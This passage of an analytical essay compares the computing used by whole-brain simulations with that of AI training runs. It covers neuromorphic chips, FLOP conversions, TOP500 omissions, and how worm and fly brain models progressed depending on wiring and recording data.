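These runs used steps of 0.1 milliseconds. With 1-millisecond steps, the sugar test took 0.012 seconds, about 350 times faster than Brian 2, which still used the shorter steps. The main result is that Loihi 2's speed depends strongly on activity. Loihi 2 takes 30 times longer at 40 Hz than at 0.5 Hz, while Brian 2 takes almost as long to simulate a quiet brain as a busy one. This is good evidence that event-driven hardware works as intended. It is weaker evidence on whether such hardware beats a GPU, because the team compared it only with ordinary processors and did not report energy use.

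Twelve Loihi 2 chips can hold up to 12 million neurons, by Intel's count. The fly brain used only about 1% of that capacity, mainly because the chips ran out of space for the instructions that route spikes. At the same density, all of Hala Point could hold 96 fly brains, or 13 million neurons.

A year later Ye fitted a larger network onto a single low-cost FPGA. The network covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. When a neuron fires, most programs queue a separate entry for each of its targets, which can number up to 11,200. Ye's design queues one 64-bit entry per spike and looks up the targets only when the spike is due. This reduced the peak size of the queue by about 96% without changing the results.

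In 2,000 tests with images of handwritten digits, the system ran 100 milliseconds of network activity in 87 milliseconds on average and never took more than 93. Very bright images slowed it to slightly below real time. Loihi 2 is much faster when the network is quiet, but Ye's result suggests that using memory carefully matters at least as much as using a specialised chip.

### Why AI developers train on GPUs

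Training large AI models involves little of the sparse activity that makes these chips efficient. Neuromorphic chips reduce the energy used to move data, but training on GPUs already uses fairly little energy for this, because GPUs reuse each weight they fetch for many tokens. Hala Point's advertised efficiency of 15 trillion operations per second per watt assumes that nine in ten connections are absent and that the chips calculate only when spikes arrive.

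Spikes also make training harder. The backward pass uses a measure of how much a neuron's output would change if its input changed slightly. For a spiking neuron this is almost always zero, because the neuron either fires or doesn't. Researchers get around this with surrogate gradients, which replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve during the backward pass. Heidelberg University lists surrogate gradients among the methods for training networks on BrainScaleS-2. But the standard form of the method stores the state of every neuron at every time step, which takes a lot of memory.

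Memory is the scarcest resource on neuromorphic chips. Hala Point's 140,544 cores have about 18 gigabytes for synapses in total, less than a quarter of the memory of one H100. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers, so storing them would require about 45 Hala Points, and training needs several times as much memory.

The field has also lacked a task that would justify large investments. In *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017), James Aimone, who later worked on the fly simulation, wrote that neuromorphic platforms had met with "mixed receptions due to their lack of clear applications". He also asked whether they offered repeated gains, as Moore's law had, or a single improvement in efficiency. He hoped that discoveries about the brain would keep producing better algorithms for such chips. AI advanced very quickly after 2017, but mainly with dense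 networks on GPUs, and each success gave developers more reason to improve GPU software.

Advocates reply that AI is becoming sparser. Hector Gonzalez, a co-founder of the company that sells SpiNNaker 2, told TU Dresden that mainstream AI increasingly relies on "dynamic, sparse algorithms" because energy is scarce. Many recent language models do use only part of their parameters for each token. But the active parts are dense matrices, and developers can group the tokens that need the same part, so GPUs still run these models well.

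Gonzalez also points out that SpiNNaker 2 isn't limited to spiking neurons. In The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*, he says users can control each of Sandia's 175,000 cores separately, which is very hard to do on a GPU. Sandia has used the machine to calculate how heat spreads through a material by following many random paths. Each path branches differently, so such problems may suit independent cores better than a GPU, which works best when it does the same thing to a lot of data at once.

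SpiNNcloud renamed itself Sparxity in 2026 and is moving into inference, the running of AI models after training, which is a more promising use. When a model writes text for a single user, each two-byte weight is used in only two operations per token, or 1 FLOP per byte. An H100 needs about 300 FLOPs per byte to stay busy, so most of its arithmetic power goes unused, and memory close to the processors would help. But JUBIS has only about 82 gigabytes of memory on its chips, a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B's weights require, so most of the weights would have to come from the slower memory beside each chip.

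## One chart for both histories: choosing units and counting omitted machines

The obvious way to compare a brain simulation with an AI training run is by the total number of operations each performed. Brain modellers rarely publish that total, but nearly all the numbers needed to calculate it are available for the 2026 CerebroSim run. It used about a millionth as many operations as a large training run. By other reasonable measures, the training run was anywhere from several thousand to tens of billions of times larger.

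### CerebroSim in FLOP

The conversion takes four steps:

- **Peak speed:** 18,432 nodes × 1.206 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each is 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
- **Share of peak:** the program sustained 2.444 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 1.1%.
- **Running time:** calculation took 2,867 to 2,930 seconds, and waiting for messages added to that. Feng and colleagues report 91% efficiency compared with a small run, which suggests about 3,200 seconds in all.
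- **Total:** 2.444 × 10¹⁶ × 3,200 is about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 7 × 10¹⁹ without the waiting time.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is more than a million times larger, and Grok 4's training run, estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about 6 million times larger.

The 1.1% figure is correct if CerebroSim used 64-bit arithmetic. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which describes another program on LineShine, lists the machine's processor as twice as fast with 32-bit numbers. Feng and colleagues don't say whether they used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. If they used 32-bit numbers, CerebroSim reached only 0.55% of peak.

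Even 1.1% isn't unusually low. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine reached 80% of its peak on Linpack, the linear-algebra test behind the ranking. On HPCG, which moves much more data per calculation, it reached 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which was only 0.8% of its peak but still the best HPCG result of any listed machine.

A bigger problem is that Feng and colleagues don't explain how they counted the 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Updating 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons 10,000 times per simulated second takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP at 4 FLOP per update. Delivering spikes through 100 trillion synapses at 3 Hz adds 3 × 10¹⁴, for a total of about 4 × 10¹⁵ per simulated second. If CerebroSim had done only this arithmetic, it would have simulated more than five hours of brain activity in under an hour, which is hard to believe. The count must include a lot of other work, such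 as generating random background input.

### Landmarks in the same units

For most older brain simulations, the only option is to estimate the minimum arithmetic the model needs and divide it by the running time. The first three rows below use this method. The C2 estimate assumes two operations per synaptic event because its synapses could learn. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

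| Run | Machine's peak (FLOP/s) | Sustained (FLOP/s) | Share of peak | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2, mouse-scale, 2006 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.2% | 2 × 10¹¹ per simulated second |
| C2, cat-scale, 2009 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.07% | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ per simulated second |
| PD14 on 24 processors, 2018 | About 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.02% | 5 × 10⁹ per simulated second |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 7.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ per simulated second |
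| CerebroSim, 2026 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1% | 8 × 10¹⁹ for the run |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3.2 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹¹ | About 30% | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | About 40% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

The AlexNet row assumes six days of training on two cards with a peak of 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s each. The mouse cortex total uses the slowest reported speed, 32 seconds of computing per simulated second.

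A change in counting probably explains most of the large apparent gain in brain simulations' efficiency between 2018 and 2025. The 2025 and 2026 teams reported or estimated the operations their programs performed, including overheads. CerebroSim used about 0.0006% of LineShine's peak by the minimum count, assuming ten seconds of simulated activity.

The usual formula for training compute also gives a minimum, because it leaves out work such as recalculating values to save memory. Comparing a training total from this formula with CerebroSim's 8 × 10¹⁹ therefore makes the brain simulation look bigger than it would if both were counted the same way.

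### How big is the gap?

Six measures of the same two runs give very different answers. The first two rows assume that CerebroSim simulated ten seconds at 3 Hz.

| Measure | CerebroSim | Grok 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections used | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 80 billion |
| Minimum arithmetic | 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 billion |
| Operations performed | 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 million |
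| Machine capacity occupied | 7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 180,000 |
| Cost of hardware time | $10,000 | $240 million | 24,000 |
| Electricity | 30 MWh | 240 GWh | 8,000 |

A connection counts as used when it delivers a spike or when a training program does one multiplication and one addition with a weight. Capacity is peak speed multiplied by running time. xAI hasn't published the details needed for the last three rows, so those rows are calculated as if Grok 4 had trained on H100s at 40% of peak speed, with each chip drawing 700 watts and costing $30,000, spread over five years. LineShine's price isn't public either, so the table uses the $600 million that Zanichelli and colleagues give as typical for a top supercomputer, also spread over five years. CerebroSim's electricity use is its share of the 42.2 megawatts LineShine draws while running Linpack.

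The gap narrows towards the bottom because CerebroSim occupied most of a very large machine but used very little of its arithmetic capacity. Money and electricity are the fairest measures for deciding what to fund, since an idle processor costs nearly as much as a busy one. Minimum arithmetic is better for comparing how much computation each kind of model requires.

Total operations are an odd measure for a brain simulation. Training ends when the developer stops adjusting the model, but a simulation runs for as long as its users want. Running CerebroSim for ten times as long would multiply its total by ten without improving the model, whereas the number of operations per simulated second doesn't depend on how long the simulation runs.

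Computing speeds and totals are easy to confuse. A chart in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* shows AI computing from 2000 to 2025, with horizontal lines for the fly, mouse and human brain. The caption labels the data "inference compute" but describes the vertical axis as training computation. Simulating a brain requires a certain speed, so the brain's line has no fixed height on an axis of totals. A simulation that needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s uses 10¹⁹ FLOP in one second and about 10²⁸ FLOP in 30 years, and the line could be drawn at either total.

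### How the measure changes the trend

The choice of measure also affects how quickly brain simulation appears to have grown. Between C2's cat-scale run in 2009 and the Digital Brain in 2023, the doubling time could be anything from 20 months to almost six years:

| Measure | C2, 2009 | Digital Brain, 2023 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.6 billion | 86 billion | 54-fold | 2.4 years |
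| Synapses | 8.9 trillion | 47.8 trillion | 5.4-fold | 5.8 years |
| Synaptic events per second of computing | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 5.1 × 10¹² | 370-fold | 20 months |
| Machine's speed (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | About 10¹⁷ | 200-fold | 22 months |

Most charts use neuron counts because they are easy to find and to compare with those of animals. But Compass simulated over 500 billion neurons in 2012, and no later run has matched it. A chart of record neuron counts would be flat for the next 14 years, even though simulations became much faster and better connected in that time. Leaving out Compass because its neurons were so simple would make the chart show growth, but it would require a cutoff for how simple a simulation's neurons can be.

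Synapse counts are harder to inflate and show how much memory a simulation needs. But they don't distinguish synapses that can learn from those the program regenerates for each spike. They also don't measure speed, where much of the improvement occurred. The Digital Brain ran about ten times faster than C2 relative to real time, even though its neurons fired seven times as often.

Synaptic events per second combine size, speed and activity, and come closest to measuring the work a point-neuron simulation does. By this measure, brain simulation kept pace with hardware. The comparison slightly favors the Digital Brain, because C2 had to process each synapse twice for learning. Many papers leave out the firing rate or the running time, so the count is often impossible to calculate.

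None of these measures reflects how detailed a model is. By neuron and synapse counts, the Fugaku mouse cortex looks hardly more advanced than C2's mouse-scale run 19 years earlier, although it did about a million times as much arithmetic per simulated second. Counting compartments or FLOP would rank the newer model higher, but it would also raise a model's rank for added detail that doesn't affect the network's behaviour, and nobody knows which details affect it.

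The real-time factor has the clearest practical meaning because it determines how long a researcher waits for a result, but used alone it favours small networks.

### Precision and energy

LineShine is the fastest machine on the TOP500 by Linpack, which requires 64-bit accuracy. On a version of the test that lets machines do most of the calculation with shorter numbers, El Capitan comes first with 1.67 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and LineShine fourth with 7.9 × 10¹⁸. Technology and policy experts told Reuters that LineShine's ranking did not make it the world's fastest computer for AI (Express Tribune, 2026). The choice of test also affects brain simulation. Fugaku is ninth on Linpack, with about a quarter of El Capitan's speed, but third on HPCG, where it nearly matches El Capitan.

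Counting all operations equally makes sense if 16-bit numbers are good enough for the job, as they mostly are for AI training. A neural simulation takes thousands of tiny steps per simulated second, and rounding can erase small changes. For example, if a program stores a neuron's voltage as a 16-bit floating-point number in millivolts, the closest values it can represent near a resting voltage of −65 are about 0.06 apart. With a 10-millisecond time constant and 0.1-millisecond steps, each step's change rounds to zero once the voltage is within about 3 millivolts of rest, so the voltage stops decaying. Storing the difference from rest instead avoids this particular error, so 16-bit speeds have some relevance to brain simulation, but a program written for 64-bit numbers can't simply switch to 16-bit ones.

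Measuring energy avoids having to define an operation and allows a comparison with real brains. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) used a detailed Blue Brain simulation of 10 million neurons to make this comparison. The simulation drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second, using about 7.8 × 10⁹ joules. They estimated that scaling it up to a human brain would require 2.7 gigawatts, compared with their figure of 12 watts for the brain itself.

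They concluded that brains are 9 × 10⁸ times more energy-efficient, but 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is only 2.3 × 10⁸. After adjusting for the simulation's slowness, they put the ratio at 2.7 × 10¹³, but their inputs give about 6.5 × 10¹². This fourfold discrepancy matters much less than their treating the ratio as a property of computers in general and using it to argue that superintelligent AI would need more electricity than the United States can generate.

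The ratio of a simulation's energy use to a brain's depends heavily on the model. If CerebroSim simulated ten seconds, it used about 500 million times as much energy as a 20-watt brain would in that time. That ratio is roughly 12,000 times smaller than Blue Brain's. Stiefel and Coggan would object that point neurons are far too simple and that any machine as capable as a brain must do a similar amount of computation. But AI systems already do skilled work without simulating ion channels, so the energy used by a detailed brain simulation is a poor guide to how much energy AI needs.

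### What the TOP500 leaves out

Owners choose whether to submit their machines to the TOP500. LineShine had never appeared on the list before it took first place in June 2026. According to TOP500 (2026), the November list had the same top ten and only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and no other big system from China was reported.

*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of steel in nuclear reactors, used two other big Chinese systems: Tianhe-3, with a 64-bit peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and New Sunway, with 1.5 × 10¹⁸. If they reached 80% of peak on Linpack, as LineShine does, they would rank fourth and fifth. A Chinese team won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize with a calculation on New Sunway, months before Frontier became the first listed machine to pass 10¹⁸. The official date for that milestone may therefore be too late, and LineShine's sudden appearance makes growth in 2026 look faster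 than it was.

Leaving AI clusters out of the TOP500 has a bigger effect. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical speed of Colossus, with its original 100,000 H100s, at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. That is 57 times El Capitan's Linpack speed when it took first place in 2024. The TOP500 uses 64-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Colossus would therefore have had a 64-bit peak of 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about four times El Capitan's result. Most of the apparent gap comes from comparing 16-bit with 64-bit arithmetic, although Colossus would probably still have ranked first.

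This correction isn't always possible. In 2023 Google trained language models on a cluster of 50,944 of its own TPU chips, with a 16-bit peak of over 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Google doesn't publish a 64-bit speed for these chips, because they aren't meant for 64-bit calculations. A chart of 64-bit speeds would therefore omit one of the largest computers of 2023.

Some companies submit machines to the TOP500. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, is seventh, and a SoftBank system on the list is 24 times faster with mixed precision than on standard Linpack. The list is a poor record of the hardware available for AI, but it remains a good record of government and university supercomputers outside China, the machines that most large brain simulations have used.

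### Machines without a FLOP/s rating

Most neuromorphic machines have no meaningful FLOP/s figure, since an analogue neuron performs no floating-point operations. The natural solution is to count synaptic events and convert them, but that requires an exchange rate. The FPGA cluster neuroAIx, which ran PD14 at twenty times real time, handled about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ events per second. Three defensible rates give three very different speeds:

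- **One FLOP per event**, the minimum arithmetic, gives 1.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
- **About 530 FLOP per event** gives 10¹³. This rate comes from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which compares supercomputers' arithmetic with their speed at following links in a large network. Eight machines followed a median of 1.9 billion links for every 10¹² FLOP.
- **About 23,000 FLOP per event** gives 4.4 × 10¹⁴. This is the peak speed of an RTX 4090 card divided by the number of events it handled on the same network.

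The highest result is 23,000 times the lowest. The first rate makes neuromorphic machines seem only as fast as computers from the early 1990s. The last rate compares them with a GPU doing work it is poorly suited to, so it overstates their speed on all other work. AI Impacts' rate is a reasonable compromise for tasks limited by communication. Applying that rate to AI Impacts' estimate that a brain passes 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals a second gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, towards the top of Carlsmith's range.

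Special-purpose chips raise the same difficulty. Deep Blue's place on a chart depends on whether the chart is about chess. Anton 3, a supercomputer that only simulates the motion of molecules, would be another outlier.

### Leaving out, converting or plotting separately

On a logarithmic chart, a fixed conversion factor moves a line up or down without changing its slope. If the figures for every neuromorphic machine were off by the same factor of 500, the doubling time would still be right. Errors distort the trend only when they change over time, so a good way to judge the possible remedies is by whether their errors stay constant.

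Leaving out unlisted machines makes the slope for AI too shallow, because the share of computing power missing from the chart grew. In 2012 a chart of listed supercomputers omitted little, since AlexNet trained on two gaming cards. By 2024 the same chart omitted what was probably the fastest computer in the world. Leaving out neuromorphic machines hardly affects the trend in record simulations, because researchers have run only small biological networks on them, but it would hide their advantage in speed and energy.

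Converting by synaptic events works well within brain simulation, where GPUs, FPGAs and supercomputers have all run the same network. Using this conversion to compare brain simulation with AI training introduces an error that changes over time. As AI developers moved to less precise arithmetic, each FLOP required less work, while the work of delivering a spike stayed much the same. A fixed conversion rate between FLOPs and synaptic events would therefore make AI hardware appear to pull ahead partly because each FLOP represented less work than before.

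Separate charts with the same time axis are the best choice for most purposes. Readers can compare growth rates across them without converting units, because the time it takes a quantity to double doesn't depend on its unit. But separate charts can't show which field used more computing in a given year. A table of ratios that lists its assumptions is a more honest way to show that than a single line. Separate charts also don't fix a biased sample. There are so few large neuromorphic machines that including or omitting one could change the slope a great deal.

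Undisclosed training runs mainly affect the recent end of the AI chart. From AlexNet to Grok 4, training compute doubled about every 5.1 months. If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is three times too high, the doubling time rises only to 5.4 months. But growth over the one year from Llama 3.1 405B to Grok 4 would fall from 13-fold to 4.4-fold. Claims that growth in training compute has recently sped up or slowed down therefore depend on outsiders' estimates of undisclosed figures.

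The record for brain simulation has a different gap, because nobody adds up the work done on small machines. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most computational neuroscience still uses single GPUs or small clusters. Researchers who want to understand a circuit often keep the network small and run it thousands of times with different settings, which may take more computing than one famous run on a supercomputer. A chart of the largest simulations follows a few teams that had access to top machines and a reason to use their full capacity, so it is a poor guide to how much computing neuroscientists use overall.

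### What each brain would need

Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated the hardware needed to run whole brains in real time. Their simple case uses integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. Their complex case uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives totals for the mouse and human. For the worm and fly, Schons's rule of 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes per neuron gives a rough range.

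| Brain | Neurons | FLOP/s by the per-neuron rule | Published FLOP/s | Memory | Hardware suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ | – | 0.3 to 30 MB | One GPU |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | – | 0.1 to 14 GB | One GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 1 to 2 TB | About 20 GPUs |
| Human | 86 billion | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 9 × 10¹⁷ | About 10¹⁹ | 1 to 3 PB | About 20,000 GPUs |

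Ordinary hardware is clearly enough for the worm and the fly. Schons writes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. By his rule, running them takes at least 2 billion operations per second, roughly 2,000 times what a Sun-3 workstation could do, so the chip could only have run them very slowly.

The published totals for the mouse and human are at least seven times higher than the per-neuron rule allows, probably because they include an update of every synapse at every step. A mouse brain has about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, which gives about 220 billion synapses. Updating each one 10,000 times a second takes 2.2 × 10¹⁵ updates a second, which matches the published figure at two to five FLOP per update. Storing one or two 32-bit numbers per synapse also matches the published memory figure.

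A simulation that reads all its data from memory at every step could not run in real time on 20 H100 GPUs, however fast their arithmetic. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory once, but each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. With the memory full, the simulation would run about 240 times slower than real time, not counting the time the GPUs need to exchange spikes.

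Updating synapses only when spikes arrive avoids most of that reading. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though they warn that the savings shrink in dense, busy networks and that few GPU programs support it well. At 1 Hz, a mouse brain has about 220 billion synaptic events per second. The best gaming card handled 3.6 billion per second on PD14, so about 60 such cards would be enough if exchanging spikes took no time. The estimate of 20 GPUs for a mouse is therefore plausible.

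The estimate for the human brain looks too low. The Digital Brain processed about 370 million events per second on each of its 14,012 GPUs, a tenth of what the gaming card processed on its own, partly because its GPUs had to wait for one another. At that rate, simulating 100 trillion synapses firing at 1 Hz in real time would take about 270,000 GPUs, and 1,000 trillion would take ten times as many. Schons's figure of 20,000 assumes much better hardware than the Digital Brain used, and even then he expects the GPUs to spend most of their time moving data.

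Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their estimates cover only the core equations, use 16-bit arithmetic, and assume that connections between chips don't become the bottleneck. Neither case includes long-term learning, so the simulated brain couldn't form new memories. Both cases also omit hormone-like signals between neurons and all non-neuronal brain cells. Even the complex case isn't an upper limit, because a model with hundreds of compartments per neuron would need proportionally more of each computing resource.

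By the published numbers, El Capitan could run the simplest human model in real time. It has enough memory, and its speed on the mixed-precision test is above the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s required. LineShine reached four-fifths of the required speed on that test and has more than enough memory. Yet CerebroSim, a model of about this size and simplicity, probably ran tens or hundreds of times slower than real time using most of LineShine.

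## Whether hardware growth predicts better models

In 1986, when biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, a Cray-2 supercomputer could do about a billion operations a second. El Capitan is more than a billion times faster, yet nobody has built a faithful simulation of the worm. Over the same four decades, AI progressed from NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, to agents that can do a day's programming.

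People who forecast from hardware trends usually rely on one of two claims. The strong claim is that more computing power brings better models, so a chart of hardware growth also shows progress in models. The weak claim is that computing power sets the earliest date a model could exist. Sandberg and Bostrom made only the weak claim in their 2008 roadmap.

### Forty years of worm models

By Schons's rule of 1 to 10 million operations per second for each neuron, the worm's 300 neurons need 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ operations per second. A Cray-2 could have run a worm at roughly natural speed in 1986, the year the worm's wiring diagram was published. Under the weak claim, the earliest date for a digital worm is therefore about 1986. That may well be correct as an earliest date, but it is of little use for forecasting because it is at least 40 years too early.

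The worm's wiring diagram left out most of what a modeller needs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it combined pieces of several worms and listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly between cells. Only a few worm neurons seem to fire spikes. The rest pass on gradual changes in voltage, so an integrate-and-fire model would be wrong for them.

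In 2023 Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts the worm's activity. They activated neurons with light while recording others, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, partly because worm neurons release neuropeptides, molecules that can act on a cell without a synapse. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, and no simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them.

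OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, tried to model the whole worm, from ion channels to muscles. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the project estimated many values from related channels in other species. Its neural model drives a simulated body but receives no sensory feedback from it. The digital worm can crawl, but it can't learn or find its way by smell or temperature.

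BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, added the missing feedback. It has 136 multi-compartment neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and its body has 96 muscles. The team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and adjusted the synapses until the network's pattern of correlations resembled one measured in real worms. The model then moved towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Removing the synapses or the neurons' branches stopped the model from moving forward properly.

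This is good evidence that the model's parts contribute to its behaviour, but the model covers less than half the worm's neurons and only one kind of movement. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of "a specific behavioral regime" rather than a complete digital twin.

Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict a worm's neural activity without modelling its biology. The networks could predict roughly 20 time steps ahead, or about 14 seconds. In the type of network that improved most with more data, doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Progress on this task therefore follows a trend that depends on the number of worms recorded.

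Recording that many worms is plausible. At 16 minutes each, a typical session in one of the larger studies, it would take 2,240 hours. Schons puts the cost of an hour of neural recording at thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, which suggests a total of somewhere between $2 million and a few tens of millions. The estimate extrapolates far beyond a short trend, and a model that predicts neural activity well would still not be an emulation. But the estimate suggests that worm research has lacked money and coordination as well as technology.

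### What changed for the fruit fly

Models of the fly brain improved greatly in five years. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) describes a network of 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses. Its developers had images of individual neurons but no complete wiring diagram, so they used software to guess which neurons connected and in which direction signals travelled.

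Five years later, Shiu and colleagues (2024) used a connectome with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modeled each cell as a very simple integrate-and-fire neuron and set its effect on others from its connections and predicted neurotransmitter. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the team confirmed this in live flies by activating those neurons with light.

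Better hardware explains very little of this. Updating the neurons 10,000 times a second, at 4 FLOP per update, takes only about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. On an ordinary computer, the standard simulator in the Loihi 2 comparison took 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of the sugar test. A large computer of the early 1990s could have run the model, but nobody had the wiring data for it then.

But the model passed a fairly narrow test. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model didn't fly, learn or socialise. The path from a taste neuron to a feeding muscle is also short, so errors have little chance to build up.

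The more recent map of a male fly's nervous system shows that mapping can be much harder than running a model. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), the map took three institutions ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading (checking and correcting the computer's tracing of each neuron). Two days after the map was published in September 2026, a graduate student with help from GPT-6 Astra had the 166,700-neuron network controlling a fly in the video game *Minecraft*.

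### Realistic movement from the wrong brain

The *Minecraft* fly is weak evidence that the simulated brain works like a real one. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists other demonstrations in which developers used the same wiring to play *Doom*, parallel park and trade Bitcoin. Real flies do none of these things, so much of the apparent skill must come from what the developers attached to the network.

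Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, demonstrated the problem deliberately. They connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body:

1. The fly's body sent sensory signals to the worm's neurons.
2. Activity spread through the worm's network to its motor neurons.
3. A separate artificial network translated the motor neurons' activity into movements of the fly's legs.
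4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the artificial network until the body walked like a real fly.

The result walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and its neurons evolved for crawling. Brunton and colleagues call it "biologically meaningless".

They released it two weeks after Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and showed it controlling a virtual body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who suspects that any random network connected in the same way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 fly model and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

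Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power, and more of it would probably make virtual animals move more convincingly. The strong claim may therefore be true if "better" means more lifelike behaviour. But more computing power could harm emulation, because a powerful learning system can hide errors in the brain model behind it. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggests a sensible check, which is to replace the real wiring with random wiring and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

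### How little of a brain anyone can record

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better brain models is experimental data, and that neither hardware nor algorithms matter as much. The table combines their figures with Schons's:

| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | State of the wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About 50% | Complete, for about ten animals |
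| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | About 1% | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 2% | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | Almost none | One cubic millimetre, or about a millionth |

Even the high percentages overstate how much neural activity is recorded. Most whole-brain recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and take only 1 to 30 images a second, too few to detect individual spikes. The worm figure comes from animals held still. When a worm crawls, its head moves nearly twice its own width every second, and researchers can follow fewer than a third of its neurons.

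The fly has a better whole-brain model than the worm, even though researchers have recorded from a much smaller share of the fly's neurons. This is probably because simple spiking models describe fly neurons reasonably well, so Shiu and colleagues could make useful predictions from wiring and neurotransmitters alone. The most useful kind of data therefore differs between animals.

Neural recording has improved much more slowly than computing. In 2011 Stevenson and Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), Urai, Doiron and colleagues report that the trend has held since, with optical imaging improving faster. At the 7.4-year rate, going from a million neurons to the mouse's 70 million would take about six doublings, or 45 years. Urai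 and colleagues expect a recording of a whole mouse brain in 20 to 100 years.

Counting measurements per second gives a more favourable trend. Schons writes that researchers could sample about five cells 200 times a second in the 1980s, and can now record a million cells 20 times a second. He describes this as a thousandfold improvement, but his figures give 20,000-fold. Computers improved by far more than either figure. Recording every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would take another 700-fold increase. Extending the trend that far ignores the difficulty that light doesn't penetrate deep into a living brain.

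Wiring maps have no such limit, because researchers make them from dead tissue and can take as long as they need. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for flies and zebrafish. Mouse neurons are larger and have many more branches, so proofreading one takes a person 40 hours or more and costs about $1,000, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. Proofreading a whole mouse brain at that price would cost $70 billion. To map each brain for about $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

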